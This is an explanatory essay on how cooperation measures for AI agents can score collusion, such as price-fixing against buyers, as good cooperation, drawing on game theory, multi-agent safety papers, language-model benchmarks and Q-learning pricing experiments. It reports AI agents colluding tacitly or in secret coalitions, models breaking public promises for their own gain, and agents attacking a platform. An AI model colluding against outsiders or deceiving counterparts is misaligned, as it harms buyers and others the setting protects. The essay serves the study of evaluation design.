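# Collusion among AI agents as a false positive in cooperation measures

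## Cooperation, collusion and what a false positive means here

Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of outsiders whose interests the setting exists to protect. Firms that agree to keep prices up collude against their buyers, and bidders who agree to keep bids down collude against the seller. Software agents can do both. Separately, researchers study how well AI agents cooperate and often report the result as a number, called a cooperation measure or cooperation score. This number should show how far agents act for mutual benefit when each could gain by not doing so.

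A cooperation score usually counts only the outcomes for the agents under test, the insiders. It therefore leaves out losses to outsiders, the people and agents who are affected by the cooperation but not party to it, such as buyers, excluded rivals or the public. Two agents that fix a price can score high for cooperation while their buyers pay more. That score is a false positive if someone reads it as a sign that the agents behave well towards others.

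### The prisoner's dilemma

Many cooperation tests go back to the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at RAND, an American research institute, around 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game easier for psychologists at Stanford to follow. The economist Rasmusen (2005), who wrote to Tucker about it, dates Tucker's handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957.

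In his online encyclopedia entry *prisoner's dilemma*, Darling calls the suspects Al and Bob. The police have arrested them for a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor tells each man that if he confesses while his accomplice stays silent, he will go free and his testimony will put the accomplice in prison for a long time. In the usual telling, if both confess, both serve a fairly long sentence, and if both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of something minor.

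Game theorists strip the story down to two moves, "cooperate" (stay silent) and "defect" (confess), and four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to the one who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

T > R > P > S.

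Since T > R and P > S, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get P each, although both would prefer R. When the game repeats, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

A social dilemma is the same problem with any number of parties. Each gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models fish from a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Restraint on the lake preserves a stock that all the fishers need, so researchers would understandably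 want agents to score higher on this benchmark.

In the story of Al and Bob, cooperating means keeping quiet about a bank robbery. The pair does best when neither talks, but then the prosecutor can't convict them of the robbery. The prosecutor designed the offer so that each man does better by defecting, and anybody who thinks the men are guilty will hope that it works. Yet the game includes no payoff for the prosecutor or the bank. The standard example of cooperation therefore already involves an outsider who loses when the players cooperate.

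### Two sellers in the same position

An oligopoly is a market with few sellers. In the smallest case, here with made-up numbers, two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 4 a unit. A hundred buyers would each pay up to 10 for one unit, and another twenty would each pay up to 8. Each seller charges either 9 or 7. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, and split evenly when the prices match. The buyers' surplus in the last column is the most they would have paid for what they bought, minus what they paid.

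| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 250 | 250 | 100 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 360 | 320 |
| 7 | 9 | 360 | 0 | 320 |
| 7 | 7 | 180 | 180 | 320 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 360, R = 250, P = 180 and S = 0. Charging 9 is "cooperate" and undercutting is "defect". If the sellers act independently for a single round, both charge 7. That outcome is the competitive baseline, and any price above it is supracompetitive, whatever produced it.

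When both sellers move from 7 to 9, their joint profit rises from 360 to 500, an insider gain of 140. The buyers' surplus falls from 320 to 100, an outsider loss of 220. The difference of 80 goes to nobody, because the twenty buyers who would have paid 8 now go without and the value of that trade is lost. The sellers' entire gain comes from the buyers, but without its last column the table would show only two agents escaping a dilemma.

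The sellers do not need a contract for this. In repeated play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. Suppose each seller charges 9 until the other undercuts, and 7 for ever after. Undercutting then brings an extra 110 once and costs 70 in every later round. If a seller values money in the next round at δ times money in this one, sticking to 9 pays whenever

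δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 110 / 180 ≈ 0.61.

The formula is the same whether the players are fishers limiting their catch to preserve a lake or firms colluding to keep a price high. The same patience and credible threats sustain both kinds of behavior.

*Axelrod Meets Cournot*, by Dixon, Wallis and Moss, applies the political scientist Robert Axelrod's method to competing firms. Axelrod had become known for tournaments in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma played one another. The paper describes a similar tournament between firms in a duopoly where each firm chooses how much to produce, and each firm's rule set its output according to the rival's previous output. The winning rule came close to simple profit maximisation. But when the economists let the more successful rules spread through the population at the expense of the others, they found very strong forces towards collusion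 or something near it. The firms' customers would presumably not welcome this result, even though some people treat Axelrod's tournaments as good news about the evolution of cooperation.

### The warning of 2020

AI researchers who work on cooperation recognised this problem early. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They called this task relatively well defined "for any given situation and set of agents". What counts as an improvement in joint welfare then depends on who is in the set. They began their discussion of possible downsides there, writing that greater skill at cooperation should by definition help those who cooperate but may harm those they leave out. Their examples include criminals who trade through darkweb reputation systems, groups that work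 together to transfer value from society to themselves, and colluding bidders in an auction.

Dafoe and colleagues also argued that competition can draw out effort, reveal private information and send resources where they do most good, and that cooperation that undermines competition destroys those benefits. For this reason societies forbid students to share answers in an exam and firms to coordinate their prices. They still hypothesized that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. They argued that the gains to cooperators are a first-order effect and will often outweigh the harms to the excluded, which are second-order. They expected increases in coercive skill largely to cancel out when everyone has them, and they pointed to biological and cultural history, where larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic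 ones.

Much depends here on the word "broadly". In the market above, two sellers have the skill, and the 120 buyers have no comparable way to act together. The second-order harm of 220 exceeds the first-order gain of 140. Dafoe and colleagues conceded that the strength of their argument depends on the social context, and left open the question of when more cooperative skill does net harm. A test that records only the cooperators' payoffs cannot help to answer it.

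### What counts as collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate when others don't want them to. They acknowledge that collusion has no universal definition, but take its usual meaning to be "secretive cooperation" between two or more parties that harms someone else. For AI systems, they do not require intent or illegality, which people often associate with collusion. It may make no sense to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not yet cover what the agents do.

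The report also repeats the common distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't. It adds that the distinction may not hold for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from that of humans.

A more formal definition comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). They compare two joint policies, that is, two complete sets of strategies for all the players. Call the baseline π and the alternative π′, and write U for a player's expected payoff. The alternative is weakly collusive if

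U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim,

with at least two colluders and one victim. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses only the weak form, since it captures harm without assuming that the agents are rational. There is a catch, though. The victims must be players in the game. If the modeller writes down a game with two sellers and treats the buyers as part of the scenery, the sellers have no one to collude against.

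Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reject the use of payoffs altogether. They doubt that language models have coherent utilities, and they judge collusion by harm, as defined by an external party. Their example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off. Someone outside the group, such as the platform's operator, sorts the possible actions into harmful and acceptable ones. A group colludes when its members have communicated and all of them then take the harmful action. Communication includes sending messages through intermediaries and observing one another's past actions. They would have preferred to require that the communication caused the harmful action, but they settled for correlation because testing for causation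 needs counterfactual runs, which are not always possible. If the members have not communicated, they call the behaviour only coordination.

In the first case, two pricing agents form a cartel by exchanging private messages and settling on a price of 9. Hammond and colleagues' definition fits easily, because the agents cooperate in secret at the buyers' expense. It fits less well if the agents announce their deal in public, though the buyers lose the same 220. Rose and colleagues' definition does not require secrecy, but it does require the external party to judge the price harmful, and that party may have interests of its own. The two sellers take in 900 at a price of 9 and 840 at a price of 7. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales therefore earns more from the cartel than from competition, so the external party should be someone accountable to the buyers.

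*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) has a similar difficulty because it defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the system designer's intended rules. A designer who sells pricing software to both firms might be content with 9.

Two agents that never exchange a message can still both end up at 9, because each watches the other's posted price and has learned that undercutting brings retaliation. Hammond and colleagues class this as tacit collusion, even though neither agent intended it. The word "secretive" fits this case poorly, as there is no agreement to hide. Rose and colleagues also class it as collusion, because they count watching past prices as communication. The law is often more lenient. Courts in the United States do not treat parallel pricing as an offence in itself, and look for further evidence, such as contact between the firms.

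The definitions give different results when the agents cannot see each other's prices. Suppose both run on the same model, and each charges 9 because it reasons that its twin will probably choose as it does. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning as a possible way out of conflict, and they note that decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. The twins merely coordinate under Rose and colleagues' definition, but they are weakly collusive under the payoff definition if the buyers count as players. The buyers pay the same in all these cases, which is a good reason to judge collusion by the loss to outsiders and to treat messages and secrecy as evidence of how that loss came about. It is harder to decide which losses should count, because a rival who loses customers to a better product also suffers a loss, and no one would call that collusion.

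### False positives and false negatives

A statistical test checks data against a default assumption. Rejecting the default when it is true is a type-I error, or false positive; keeping it when it is false is a type-II error, or false negative. Rose and colleagues use these terms for a collusion detector whose default is that nobody colludes, so their false positive is an innocent group suspected of collusion. For a cooperation measure, the positive result is a finding of cooperation, so the labels swap. If two price-fixing agents pass as good cooperators, the cooperation measure has produced a false positive, whereas a collusion detector that missed them would have produced a false negative.

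If a score gives the share of moves that are "cooperate", two sellers who charge 9 in every round score 100%, because they did cooperate in every round. The score correctly shows that these agents can keep up a mutually profitable arrangement. It becomes a false positive when someone takes it to mean that the agents behave well towards others or are safe to deploy in a market. More runs or a tighter confidence interval would not correct that misreading, and would only make the reader more confident in it.

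The opposite error, a false negative, is a low score for agents that compete as they should. Sellers who charge 7 in every round score zero, yet their buyers are 220 better off than the cartel's. A developer who picked pricing agents by this score would choose the cartel over the competitors, and one who trained agents to raise the score would teach them to fix prices. Hammond and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate models' cooperative capabilities and also test them for dangerous capabilities such as collusion. In the sellers' game, a run in which the sellers fix prices is evidence of both.

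Some collusion lowers a cooperation score. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to work together, includes tests in which some agents are told to form a secret coalition and disrupt the others. It measures the damage as regret, the shortfall from the best result the whole group could have reached. The victims belong to the group, so their losses count in its total. Transcripts are a less certain guide, because the scale that *Colosseum* gives to a language model acting as judge places "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation" one grade below "clear coordination consistent with collusion". When sellers collude, their buyers' losses are not counted in the total. If everyone whose payoff enters the score is part of the collusion, the score can rise as the damage to others grows.

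## How cooperation scores are computed and where outsiders drop out

Researchers compute cooperation scores in four main ways. They count cooperative moves, place the agents' payoffs on a scale between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, apply a welfare function to those payoffs, or use a written rubric to rate an agent's tendency to cooperate. When two sellers fix the price at 9, the first three methods give them the highest score a pair can get. Whether a rubric does too depends on the goal the test sets for the agent.

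### Counting cooperative moves

The simplest score needs only a record of what each agent did and a label for each possible move:

share of cooperative moves = number of cooperative moves / number of all moves.

Language models allow a variation on this because a tester can read the probability a model gives to each answer. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, turned games such as the prisoner's dilemma into short stories with multiple-choice endings. They recorded the cooperative option's share of the total probability a model gave to the options offered. Among OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, larger ones tended to cooperate more. Those models are long out of date, but the paper's method of labelling moves is still instructive.

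Chan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to invent situations in which two parties face a prisoner's dilemma, with action A as cooperation and action B as defection. The instructions described A as "good for the collective", but the required incentives concerned only the two parties, so the collective included no one else. In the sellers' market, charging 9 counts as action A.

GPT-3 wrote one of the better stories, in which Microsoft and Apple decide whether to share their patents. Sharing is the cooperative move, and in the story it would lead to faster innovation and better products. A story in which the companies agreed on prices instead could have the same incentives, but their customers would pay more.

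In a footnote to the paper, the authors define "cooperative" as consistent with maximising social welfare, and say they do not claim that AI systems should behave that way. When they rechecked the labels on a sample of 20 machine-written prisoner's dilemmas, they disagreed with the crowdworkers on 85% of them. Reviewers who struggle to confirm the incentives of two parties will probably do no better at judging the interests of a third.

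### Placing payoffs between defection and cooperation

A share of moves takes no account of how much the agents gained. Another common score does, by fixing two points on a scale:

s = (u − u_D) / (u_C − u_D).

Here u is the payoff an agent gets, u_D is what it would get if everyone defected, and u_C is what it would get if everyone cooperated. Mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. Researchers who study pricing algorithms put profits on the same kind of scale and call the result the profit gain, Δ.

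Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used this scale to compare ways of getting language models to cooperate. They set up four social dilemmas, told each model to maximise its own points, and let six models play one another in every combination. In the plain games, where each model moves once, almost all of them defected, and the average score was 0.07. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

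- Repetition, where the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds, raised the average to 0.59.
- Reputation, where partners change but players can see a new partner's history, brought it to between 0.23 and 0.32.
- Mediation, where players can let a third party move for them under rules they know in advance, brought it to 0.70.
- Contracts, where players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, brought it to 0.80.

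Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replace the others. The score in that simulation rose to 0.99 or above under repetition, mediation and contracts.

A single agent can score below 0 or above 1. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns 360 and scores about 2.6, while the seller who kept its price at 9 earns nothing and scores about −2.6. In *CoopEval*, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 under contracts, and GPT-4o averaged −0.13 in the plain games. A model can therefore raise its own score by exploiting others. The group's average is easier to interpret because it reaches 1 when everybody cooperates.

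The mechanisms rest on a theorem about games in which every player prefers some other outcome to a Nash equilibrium. Mediation and contracts can each sustain the payoffs of that better outcome among rational players. Repetition can too if the game is likely enough to continue, and so can reputation if the players also see the histories of their partners' partners. The only requirement for the better outcome is that every player prefers it to the equilibrium. Two sellers who both charge 9 meet this requirement, since each earns 250 instead of 180. They could keep the price at 9 through either of two arrangements familiar to competition lawyers: a contract under which anyone who undercuts pays the other a penalty, or a shared pricing service that charges 9 as long as both use it.

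One of the four dilemmas, the traveler's dilemma, has an obvious candidate for the victim. Each of two players names an amount from 2 to 5. If they name the same amount, both receive it. If not, the player who named the lower amount receives that amount plus 2, and the other receives the lower amount minus 2. In the economist Kaushik Basu's original story, the players are travelers claiming compensation from an airline that smashed the identical antiques they bought. The total payout is always twice the lower claim. If both players name 5 instead of 2, their score rises from 0 to 1 and the airline pays 10 instead of 4. The airline pays for every rise in the travelers' average score. Whether they have cheated it depends on what the antiques were worth, which the payoff table doesn't include.

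Tewolde and colleagues warn in their impact statement that mutually beneficial outcomes may be bad for society if the cooperating agents disregard the utilities of others. They give collusion as an example and recommend using the research with caution. The warning is sound, but a user who has only the scores can't tell which high scores it applies to.

### Applying a welfare function to the players

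A welfare function turns the payoffs of all the players into one number for the whole outcome. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, define three of them for games with two players, whose payoffs they call r and c:

- the sum, r + c;
- the minimum, min(r, c), which ranks outcomes by how the worse-off player does;
- the Nash product, (r − r_low)(c − c_low), where r_low and c_low are the lowest payoffs each player could get anywhere in the game. It rewards a high total but penalises an unequal split.

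Their benchmark contains 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a public database of AI risks. Each scenario has the structure of a classic game and gives both players payoffs between −10 and 10. A model's score is its accuracy, the fraction of cases in which it reaches the best outcome available:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[W(s_i) = W(s_i*)].

W is the welfare function, s_i is the outcome in scenario i, s_i* is the outcome with the highest welfare, and the bracket is 1 when s_i and s_i* have the same welfare and 0 otherwise. The best outcomes are the same under all three functions in 90% of the scenarios, so Cobben and colleagues mainly report results for the sum. They call the outcome with the highest sum "socially optimal".

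Across 15 models, the average accuracy was 0.61. In the prisoner's dilemmas, accuracy amounts to the share of cooperative moves, and it ranged from 0.02 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 0.98 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude 4.5 Sonnet cooperated in 75% of these dilemmas, although it nearly always defected in the plain games of *CoopEval*. The two benchmarks use different stories and prompts, so a model's cooperation score may not carry over from one test to another.

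Here is what the scores look like for the sellers' market. The scaled payoff is the average of the two sellers' scores.

| Prices | Share of cooperative moves | Scaled payoff | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 100% | 1 | 500 | 250 | 62,500 |
| 9 and 7 | 50% | 0 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 7 | 0% | 0 | 360 | 180 | 32,400 |

The cartel ranks first in every column, including the minimum. The minimum follows the philosopher John Rawls in judging an outcome by its effect on the worst-off, but it is calculated only over the players. Both players are sellers, so the effect on buyers is left out of the score.

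This doesn't make the benchmark's verdicts wrong in its own scenarios. In one of them, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The ministers are better off if both accept limits than if both speed up, and people who live within range of the drones presumably are too. The ministers' payoffs may include some concern for those people, because the scenario mentions moral and diplomatic costs to the ministers, but these could be far smaller than the harm to the people themselves. The sum of the payoffs is a good guide here because the same outcome happens to be better for both insiders and outsiders.

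*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models keep public promises. The researchers assigned a model an announcement, told it what the other players had announced, and let it choose its real move in private. They classified each broken promise by whether it raised the model's own payoff and whether it raised collective welfare. A lie that raises the model's payoff is selfish if it lowers collective welfare and win-win if it does not.

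One of Shi and colleagues' six games is the diner's dilemma, in which friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of joy and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish brings a diner 5 more units of joy and adds 1.20 to their share of the bill, so everyone is tempted to switch. But if all five switch, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2 instead of 5 − 2 = 3. Shi and colleagues define collective welfare in this game as the negative of the total bill, so a lower bill means higher welfare.

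The welfare figure is also the restaurant's revenue with a minus sign. Five cheap dishes bring in 10, for a welfare figure of −10, and five expensive ones bring in 40, for a figure of −40. When one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises by 6 and the table's joy by 5, so the diners together lose 1. If the restaurant makes more than 1 in extra profit on the expensive dish, the diners and the restaurant together gain overall. A model that promises to order the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one tells a selfish lie under the paper's definition, but the same lie could be win-win if the total included the restaurant's profit. GPT-5 told such selfish lies in half of its diner's dilemma scenarios. According to the paper, other definitions of welfare could move lies from one category to another.

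Hardly anyone would accuse five friends of colluding against a restaurant by ordering cheap food, since a restaurant has no claim to a large order. But the cooperation score would be calculated the same way for five large buyers who agree to withhold orders from a supplier until it lowers its prices.

### Rating a propensity

The fourth method does not assume that more cooperation is better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test materials for 28 propensities, which are things an AI system tends to do rather than things it can do. One of them is cooperativeness, scored from −3, for an agent that refuses to work with others even when its survival is at stake, to +3, for one that cooperates regardless of the consequences. An agent at 0 cooperates when joint work raises expected value and declines otherwise.

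Each test item describes a situation, states a goal and offers a few options, one of which is correct. It also has a range of propensity levels, [b_l, b_u], within which an agent should choose correctly at least half the time. In one item, a drone must synchronise with five others to lift a beam that it can't lift alone. Only an agent at −3 would refuse, so the range starts there. In another, a rival company asks for trade secrets, and handing them over would bankrupt the agent's own company. The correct answer is to refuse, and agents with a strong bias towards cooperation will get it wrong. A tester gives a model many items and finds the level θ that best fits its right and wrong answers.

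The evidence for the scale is still thin. GPT-4o wrote the 420 cooperativeness items, each for an intended range, and GPT-5.1 estimated the ranges without seeing the intended ones. Its estimates matched the intended range exactly for 62% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 97%. This was among the better results in the battery, but it only shows that two language models apply the rubric similarly. As Romero and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth about the right range.

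A scale that counts over-cooperation as failure guards against collusion on some items, including two whose goals themselves protect outsiders. One describes a solo programming tournament that bans collaboration, where a rival asks to share code. The agent's stated goal is to obey the rules and win, so it should refuse. In the other, an agent guards a laboratory, and a colleague under someone else's control demands help opening the airlock. The agent's goal is to keep a biohazard from escaping.

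Other items cover only harm to the agent. In one, a partner department has failed an audit and asks the agent to sign a statement that they managed the project together. The agent should refuse, because signing would trigger an investigation and its own department would lose its budget. The goal leaves out the people a false statement would mislead. The instructions for writing these items describe over-cooperation as giving up the stated objective for a counterparty's sake, which a cartel member does not do.

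Suppose a test item describes an agent that sets prices for a firm, with the goal of maximising profit, and a rival proposes that both charge 9. Joint action raises expected value, so an agent at level 0 accepts, and one that refuses shows a bias against cooperation. If the goal is instead to "maximise profit within competition law", the correct answer is to refuse, and accepting counts as over-cooperation. The scoring protects buyers only because the item's author added that phrase.

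### The same score for different harms

These examples have a common cause. Let m be the record of the insiders' moves, u the insiders' payoffs for every outcome and v the outsiders' payoffs. Any score that a tester computes from m and u alone is a function F(m, u). Two games with the same m and u therefore get the same score even if v differs, however large the harm to outsiders in one of them. This applies to the share of cooperative moves, the scaled payoff and all three welfare functions over the players. It also applies to a rubric if the text of the test is the same in both games.

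Suppose two firms repair roads in a town. A firm that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other firm 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma that *CoopEval* uses. In the first version, cooperating means lending the other firm a crane, and the town's roads reopen sooner. In the second, the town has two districts, and cooperating means not bidding for work in the other firm's district, so the town pays more. The numbers are invented.

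| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firms' payoffs | Town's payoff, lending cranes | Town's payoff, dividing the districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If both firms cooperate, they get the same scores in both versions: a share of 100%, a scaled payoff of 1, a sum of 4, a minimum of 2 and a Nash product of 4. With the town included, the total from cooperation is 6 when the firms lend cranes and −2 when they divide the districts. The total from mutual defection is 2 in both versions.

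The result assumes that the agents make the same moves in both games, which is a safe assumption if nobody tells them about the town. If they do know, some agents might refuse to divide the districts, and their scores would fall even though they were protecting the town. Two firms that compete for the town's sake get a share of 0% and a scaled payoff of 0, the same as two firms that fail to cooperate. An agent that lends cranes but refuses to divide districts would average 50% over the two games, while one that cooperates in both without considering the town would average 100%.

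### Three routes to the error

A score can fail to register harm to outsiders for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Some games don't include payoffs for outsiders. The payoff tables in *GT-HARMBENCH* have one number for each of two players, and the stories of Chan and colleagues record the incentives of two parties. The text may mention other people, but no number shows what happens to them, so their losses can't be calculated by reanalysing the results. The tester has to decide who the outsiders are, estimate what they stand to lose and add those losses to the game.

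In other cases the data cover the outsiders, but the score leaves them out. The sellers' market has a column for the buyers' surplus, the diners' bill gives the restaurant's takings, and the travellers' payoffs add up to what the airline pays. A tester can therefore correct the score without collecting more data. If the buyers count as a third player, the sum is 600 when both sellers charge 9 and 680 when both charge 7. The minimum is 100 at a price of 9, which is the buyers' surplus, and 180 at a price of 7. Both functions now give competition a higher score than the cartel, reversing the original ranking.

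A score can also include the outsiders and still hide harm to them in the total. Suppose the two sellers' collusion leads them to share a warehouse, which lowers the cost of a unit from 4 to 3. At a price of 9, they now earn 600 together, and the buyers' surplus is 100. The total of 700 is higher than the 680 under competition, even though the buyers are as badly off as under the original cartel. Dafoe and colleagues hope that the gains to cooperators will often outweigh the harms to others. They do in this case, so a summed score would count it as an improvement.

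The total can also stay the same when collusion moves money from buyers to sellers. If the sellers had no warehouse and agreed on a price of 8, all 120 buyers would still buy. The sellers would earn 480 and the buyers' surplus would be 200, which again makes 680. A sum over everybody therefore gives this cartel the same score as competition. The minimum gives the cartel a higher score, because each seller gets 240 and the buyers get 200, so the lowest figure rises from 180 to 200. That result depends on treating the buyers as one player. If they are counted individually, the twenty buyers who would pay up to 8 gain nothing at that price and 1 each at a price of 7, so the minimum is again higher under competition.

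A score that includes outsiders can therefore still hide their losses, depending on how the tester groups them and which gains are offset against those losses. In the warehouse case, the sellers gain 240 and the buyers lose 220. If the tester adds the two figures instead of reporting them separately, the result is a gain of 20 and the buyers' loss no longer appears.

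## Pricing agents trained by reinforcement learning

Economists have let software learn to set prices by trial and error, in simulated markets where it gets no instruction to collude and cannot send messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment behind much of the debate. Two pricing algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level, and their profits ended up about 85% of the way from competition to monopoly. The economists called this collusion, but a researcher who ran the same two algorithms through a cooperation benchmark could record the same 0.85 as a cooperation score.

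### The market

Two firms sell similar products, and each unit costs the firm 1 to make. Buyers differ in which product they prefer, so a firm that charges a little more than its rival loses some customers and keeps others. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the fraction of potential buyers who choose firm 1 is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [1 + exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ)],

and firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In the baseline version a, the quality of the products, is 2, and μ, which measures how different they are in buyers' eyes, is 1/4. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing.

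If the firms act independently for a single round, each charges 1.473 and earns 0.2229. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925, and each then earns 0.3375. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows that firms limited to these two prices would face a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 0.3679, R = 0.3375, P = 0.2229 and S = 0.1180.

### Learning by trial and error

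Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, which here are the firm's profits. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, one of its simpler forms. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total profit that follows if the agent charges price a in situation s and then always picks the price with the highest estimate. Later profits count for less in this total. The situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. Each firm can charge one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

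Every period runs as follows:

1. The agent finds the row for last period's prices.
2. With probability ε it picks a price at random. Otherwise it takes the price with the highest estimate in that row.
3. Both firms post their prices at the same moment, and the agent receives its profit π.
4. The agent adjusts the one cell it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over all prices a′ in its row. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new information gets, and δ is the value of profit in the next period relative to profit now. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

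The two-price version shows how small the steps are. Calvano and colleagues start each estimate at the profit a price would earn on average against a rival who prices at random, divided by 1 − δ. With two prices, this gives 5.908 for the low price and 4.555 for the high one in every row. Suppose both firms charged the high price last period and one of them now undercuts. It earns 0.3679, and its estimate for undercutting in that situation becomes

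0.85 × 5.908 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 5.908) ≈ 5.919.

If the rival had cut its price in the same period, the profit would have been 0.2229 and the estimate would have dropped to 5.897. The agent has no other model of its rival, so it learns about competition only through many thousands of adjustments like these.

Random choices let the agent learn what each price does, but they also disturb the rival's learning. The probability of a random choice therefore falls over time, with ε = exp(−βt) after t periods. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the agent still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. A run ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row.

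### High prices and the forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and measured the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is a firm's average profit once learning has finished, π_N its profit in the competitive baseline and π_M its profit under joint monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the main experiment it was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, and to just under 0.60 when one firm entered and left the market at random. Large differences in the firms' costs lowered it only to 0.71.

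The economists follow a definition under which firms collude only when they reward one another for high prices and punish one another for low ones, so that nobody gains by undercutting. High prices alone therefore don't prove collusion. If the agents had learned such a scheme, they should price competitively when it can't work, and they roughly did. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only modest extra profits. When the experimenters lowered δ to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, Δ dropped to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding, because the competitive price falls between two prices on the menu.

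In the test that persuaded many readers, the experimenters waited until learning had finished, forced one agent to undercut for a single period, and then let both agents follow their tables again. When a pair had settled at 1.78, the other agent cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period, and both prices usually climbed back over five to seven periods. In more than 95% of the runs, the agent that undercut earned less profit than if it had kept its price, by 3–4% on average. After a small forced cut, both prices first fell below the level of the cut. Calvano and colleagues argued that this further drop makes sense as punishment and would be hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

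### The same number in two literatures

Δ is the scaled payoff that Tewolde and colleagues used in *CoopEval*, with the competitive profit in place of the mutual defection payoff and the monopoly profit in place of the mutual cooperation payoff. In the two-price game, the two scores are identical because the monopoly price is the cooperative move. The language models in *CoopEval* averaged 0.80 when they could sign contracts, and the pricing agents reached 0.85 without contracts. The games differ too much for a fair comparison, but a reader who saw only these scores might well conclude that the pricing agents cooperate better.

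The buyers appear in neither formula, although the demand model determines how they fare. Economists usually measure buyers' surplus under this kind of demand as

μ ln[1 + exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ)],

which is 0 when prices are so high that nobody buys. The table applies the formula to three prices. The middle one, 1.77, is close to what two firms with equal prices must charge for a Δ of 0.85. All amounts are per potential buyer and per period.

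| Price charged by both | Δ | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| 1.77 | 0.86 | 0.642 | 0.449 | 1.091 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

If both firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the insider gain is 0.229 and the outsider loss is 0.388. The total falls by 0.159, partly because the share of potential buyers who buy something drops from 94% to 73%. In the two-price game, both firms now make the cooperative move every time, so they score 100% on the share of cooperative moves and 1 on the scaled payoff.

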